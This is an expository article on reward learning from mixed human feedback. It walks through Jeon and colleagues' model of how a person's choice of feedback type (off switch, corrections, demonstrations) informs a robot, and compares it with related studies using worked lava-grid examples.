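On the three control tasks, the mix of feedback types made less difference when the total number of pieces was equal. Nearly every combination scored close to 100 at swinging up a double pendulum and balancing a pole. In a lunar landing game, the best single type scored 115.7 and all four together scored 112.4. However, a demonstration counted the same as a rating, so equal totals did not mean equal effort.

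The mixture had a clearer advantage when conditions changed. Baur and colleagues kept the learned rewards and retrained agents in altered worlds, for example with random slips on the grids or stronger gravity and wind in the landing game. Agents that used all four types of feedback generally lost less than those that used one type or imitated the demonstrations.

They also tested what happens when the robot is wrong about the quality of its feedback. With all four types in use, they corrupted one at a time while the model still treated it as good. Scores on the grids stayed at 90 or above when the corrupted type was comparisons, ratings or stops. With corrupted demonstrations, they fell from 100 to 38 on the cliff grid, from 100 to 50 on the sparse-reward grid and from 95 to 73 on the trap grid. The simulated demonstrator had a β of 0.1 but the model used 10, the kind of overestimate that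 Ghosal and colleagues warn about. The overestimate for comparisons was even larger (5 instead of 0.01) but lowered scores far less. This may be because a demonstration enters the product as a separate choice at every step, so one careless demonstration counts as many confident judgements.

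## What does a person's choice of feedback type reveal?

Suppose a robot is heading for lava and the person watching has only an off switch. Pressing it shows that they prefer stopping the robot to letting it continue. If they could instead have pushed the robot onto other paths, pressing the switch also suggests that none of those paths seemed better to them than stopping. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between feedback types a meta-choice and model it as approximately rational, like any other choice.

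A person's choice of feedback type is informative only if they have several types available at the same moment and give feedback deliberately. A pristine carpet, for example, may show what people want, but they didn't keep it that way as an alternative to giving feedback with a switch.

When people choose the type of feedback themselves, the product of probabilities from the previous section is incomplete. Each factor gives the probability of the person's option as if the type were fixed in advance, so it omits the probability that the person would choose that type. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a failure of conditional independence, although the pieces of feedback could still be independent given the reward function.

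The paper's June 2020 version included meta-choice in the main text as one of two examples of new evidence. The final version moved the equations and simulations for meta-choice to an appendix.

### A choice of type, then a choice within it

Suppose the person can choose among $n$ types of feedback, with choice sets $\mathcal{C}_1, \dots, \mathcal{C}_n$. Each type has its own grounding function $\psi_i$ and rationality coefficient $\beta_i$. After picking type $i$, the person chooses option $c$ from $\mathcal{C}_i$ with the usual probability $P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$.

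To apply the same rule to the types themselves, the robot needs to know what a whole type stands for. Jeon and colleagues ground it in the behaviour that the person would bring about by using it:

$$\psi_0(\mathcal{C}_i) = P(\xi \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i:\, \psi_i(c) = \xi} P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

In words, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is the total probability of the options that stand for it. The value of a type is the average reward of these trajectories, and the person picks a type with probability

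$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi_0(\mathcal{C}_i)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi_0(\mathcal{C}_j)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

The new coefficient $\beta_0$ is the person's metarationality, which measures how reliably they pick the type of feedback that leads to better robot behaviour. When $\beta_0$ is zero, they pick a type at random. Because $\beta_0$ is separate from the other coefficients, the model can describe someone who rightly decides to correct a heavy robot arm but then moves it clumsily.

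The probability of the feedback $c^*$ combines the two stages:

$$P(c^* \mid r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)\, P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r)$$

The robot can usually tell which type of feedback the person used. For example, only the switch can produce "off", so the terms for the other types are zero and the sum reduces to the probability of choosing the switch times the probability of then pressing it. The robot needs the full sum when the person does nothing, because they may have decided against pressing the switch or against making a correction.

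A feedback type such as "corrections" stands for different trajectories under different reward functions, whereas an ordinary option such as "off" stands for the same trajectory whatever the person wants. Because the robot is still learning the reward function, it has to work out what the person would have done with each type under every candidate reward function, including the types they didn't use. It can also get the person's choice sets wrong. If the person doesn't know that they can push the arm, the robot will draw conclusions from the lack of a correction, even though the person never considered making one.

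In the lava example, halting is worth 0, and continuing is worth −2 under reward A (lava is bad) and +1 under reward B (lava is harmless). The robot starts with equal probability on A and B, and β = 1 for choices within each type. Suppose the person can also correct the robot's path, but every correction still crosses the lava, just at a different place, with the same rewards of −2 and +1.

Under A, someone who reaches for the switch will probably press it, so using the switch is worth −0.24 on average, compared with −2 for a correction. Under B, they will probably leave it alone, and the averages are 0.73 and 1. With β0 = 1, the person uses the switch with probability

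$$\frac{e^{-0.24}}{e^{-0.24}+e^{-2}} \approx 0.85 \ \text{ under A, and } \ \frac{e^{0.73}}{e^{0.73}+e^{1}} \approx 0.43 \ \text{ under B.}$$

After "off", belief in A is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.88}{0.85 \times 0.88 + 0.43 \times 0.27} \approx 0.87$$

A robot that ignores the choice of feedback type gives A a probability of 0.77, as before, and one that assumes β0 = 10 gives it 0.98. The extra confidence is justified only if the person compared the two types before choosing. If they picked one at random, the probability should be 0.77.

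A correction would show the effect more clearly. All the corrections have the same reward, so a robot that ignores the type learns nothing from a correction, and its belief in A stays at 0.5. A robot that takes the type into account, with β0 = 1, lowers its belief in A to 0.21, because a person who minded the lava would probably have used the switch.

Putting the switch and all the corrections into one choice set would be simpler, but the inference would then depend on the number of corrections, which is the near-duplicate problem again. With β = 1, going from one possible correction to ten would raise belief in A after "off" from 0.84 to 0.93, even though the added corrections lead to nothing new. In the two-stage model, the belief stays at 0.87.

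### Simulations of good and bad choosers

Jeon and colleagues tested the model in a grid where the reward depended on reaching a goal and avoiding lava. A simulated person could switch the robot off or correct its path. In one scene, every correction went through lava, so switching the robot off was better. In the other, the lava lay elsewhere and correcting the path was better. They then compared the regret, in new grids, of a robot that modelled the person's choice of feedback type with that of a robot that ignored it.

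The robot that modelled the choice ruled out more reward functions in both scenes. When the person switched it off, it became more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected it, it learned that reaching the goal mattered, since they could have switched it off but didn't. The two robots did equally well at β0 = 0, and the advantage from modelling the choice grew as β0 rose. This is expected, because the simulated person followed the robot's own model and the robot knew β0 exactly.

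In a second test, the robot could be wrong about β0. The person's true value was 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and the robot assumed values from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the results over 50 random reward functions. They measured regret and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the robot's belief and the one it would have held with the right β0. The divergence was very low when the true value was 2.5 or more. The largest errors came when the person chose types at random and the robot assumed they had chosen deliberately, and regret was also high in that case.

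The lava example has a similar pattern. Belief in A after "off" is 0.77 at β0 = 0, 0.91 at 2.5 and 0.98 at 10, so most of the change happens between no deliberation and a little. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption of deliberate choice if the person seems bad at choosing feedback types.

An earlier proof supports this advice. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, considered a person and a robot who share a payoff $U$. Let $H_0$ be a person who behaves in some simple way, and $R_0$ the robot that does best with that person. Let $H_1$ be a person who adapts to $R_0$ and does at least as well with it as $H_0$ did, and $R_1$ the robot that does best with $H_1$. Then

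$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best match for its own person, and the middle one holds because $H_1$ improves on $H_0$. So a simple robot with a sophisticated person never does worse than a sophisticated robot with a simple person.

Milli and Dragan studied demonstrations, but their proof applies to any game with a shared payoff. $H_0$ could be a person who picks feedback types at random, and $R_0$ a robot that ignores the choice of type. As long as people who choose deliberately do at least as well with that robot as people who choose at random, ignoring a deliberate choice is a safer mistake than reading meaning into a random one.

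One result of the second test looks odd: the correct β0 didn't always give the lowest regret. The reason is that the researchers averaged regret over the robot's belief, as if the robot drew a reward function at random from that belief and acted on it. This favours sharp beliefs. If β0 is really 1 in the lava example, A is true in 87% of the cases in which the person presses "off". A robot that believes A with probability 0.87 will draw the wrong reward function about 23% of the time. One that wrongly assumes β0 = 10 believes A with probability 0.98 and draws the wrong function only about 15% of the time. A robot that acted on its average reward instead could not expect to gain from being overconfident. (The printed formula for this score weights the feedback by the assumed β0, but the text says that the true value determines how often each type occurs.)

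### The easiest type

People may pick a feedback type because it is easy. Someone might press "off" because the button is next to them and the robot's arm is heavy. Jeon and colleagues leave both effort and information gain out of their simulations. In a footnote, they suggest adding effort to the model, since people might avoid a difficult type unless it was particularly informative.

Effort can matter a great deal, as a second version of the lava example shows. In this version, one correction takes the robot around the lava and is worth +1 under both rewards, while another leads across it. Suppose that making any correction costs the person either nothing or the equivalent of 2 units of reward, and that the robot knows which. Belief in A after "off" is then:

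| Available corrections | Effort of correcting | β0 = 1 | β0 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cross the lava | 0 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| All cross the lava | 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| One goes around it | 0 | 0.65 | 0.0009 |
| One goes around it | 2 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The 0.0009 is alarming because the person stopped the robot at the edge of the lava, and the robot became almost certain that lava is harmless. A person who used the switch instead of steering around the lava would give up about 1.1 units of reward on average if lava were bad, but only about 0.27 if it were harmless. The robot assumes a very deliberate chooser, who would almost never accept the larger loss, so it infers that lava is almost certainly harmless. Someone who panics and hits the nearest button isn't choosing this way. The robot could notice that something was wrong, because this press had a probability below 1% under its own model.

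With β0 = 10 and the higher effort, the person would nearly always use the switch, whatever they thought of lava. Their choice of type then carries almost no information, and belief in A returns to 0.77.

A reviewer of the paper by Jeon and colleagues suggested experiments to test how well the framework matches people's choices of feedback type. The final paper leaves this to future work. A search found no later experiments of this kind, although studies with other aims offer some clues.

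Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Corrections were the only type of feedback, so participants chose only whether to step in. Half supervised a robot that would have succeeded by itself in 75% of trials, and half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25%. People failed to correct 11% of the worse robot's mistakes but only 3% of the better robot's. They also interrupted 10% of the better robot's successful attempts, compared with 2% of the worse robot's.

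Both groups had the same task, so these differences came from the robot's record, not from what people wanted it to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. A robot that treats the decision to step in purely as evidence about reward will misread both groups. In the study, corrections made with more physical effort also tended to be more precise, though the correlation was weak.

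*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a system that lets people choose among those three types. The system makes slightly altered copies of each demonstration and correction, and trains neural networks to give the person's version a higher reward than the copies. For preferences, it learns from the person's ranking of the robot's trajectories. The training objective adds up a term for each type but has no term for the decision to use that type. If a person ranks two trajectories when they could have corrected one, the robot learns only from the ranking.

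In simulations with six pieces of feedback in total, using all three types led to lower regret than using any one or two. But when Mehta and Losey tested the system with 15 people, they fixed the mix at two pieces of each type, so the main results don't show what people would have chosen.

According to a footnote, participants teaching with two of the comparison methods could give full demonstrations or correct part of the robot's motion. They kept giving full demonstrations because, after two demonstrations, the robot was still far from doing the intended task. This fits the idea that people choose the type of feedback that will lead to better robot behaviour. A robot could also learn from this kind of choice, since someone who redoes the whole motion probably thinks more than one part of it is wrong.

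### The type that teaches most

Jeon and colleagues restrict meta-choice, the person's choice of feedback type, to purposeful communication, but they model the person as choosing a type for its immediate result. People who give feedback deliberately may care more about what the robot learns than about what it does next, so the model may not fit them well.

In the second version of the lava example, the two motives lead to different choices. Suppose lava is bad and the robot ignores the choice of type. Its belief in A will be 0.77 after "off" and 0.66 after a correction that takes it around the lava. Someone who wants the best result now will make the correction, and someone who wants to teach the robot about lava will press the switch. If the robot instead assumes β0 = 10 and no effort, it will take the teacher's press as near-proof that lava is harmless.

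Milli and Dragan's results for demonstrations count against having the robot model teaching as well. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids containing a goal and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants simply earned points. Others, the teachers, knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly, which someone trying only to reach the goal would have little reason to do.

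One simulated robot assumed that people were teaching, and another took their demonstrations literally. As the proof predicts, assuming teaching when people weren't teaching was worse than the opposite mistake. The literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspected that people vary in how much they teach, and found some evidence for this. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

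They also found that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can still lead the robot to worse conclusions about the reward. So adding effort or teaching to the meta-choice model might make it more realistic without making the robot better at learning what people want.

In the machine-teaching work by Larian and colleagues, an algorithm that knows the true reward function stands in for an expert who never errs. It first chooses a set of practice environments, because even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several reward functions possible. It then repeatedly picks the piece of feedback that adds the most new constraints on the reward. The algorithm chooses feedback purely to teach, so the immediate result plays no part, and the type of feedback matters only through the number of constraints it adds.

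The researchers generated 50 small grids and kept ten for testing. Robots taught by this algorithm had zero regret in the test grids, whereas robots given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback had substantial regret. The robots inferred nothing from the type of feedback they received, which suits this kind of teacher. A single demonstration can add many constraints while a stop adds one, so this teacher would tend to prefer demonstrations whether or not the robot was about to do something harmful. A robot that used the meta-choice model would mistake that preference for evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted.
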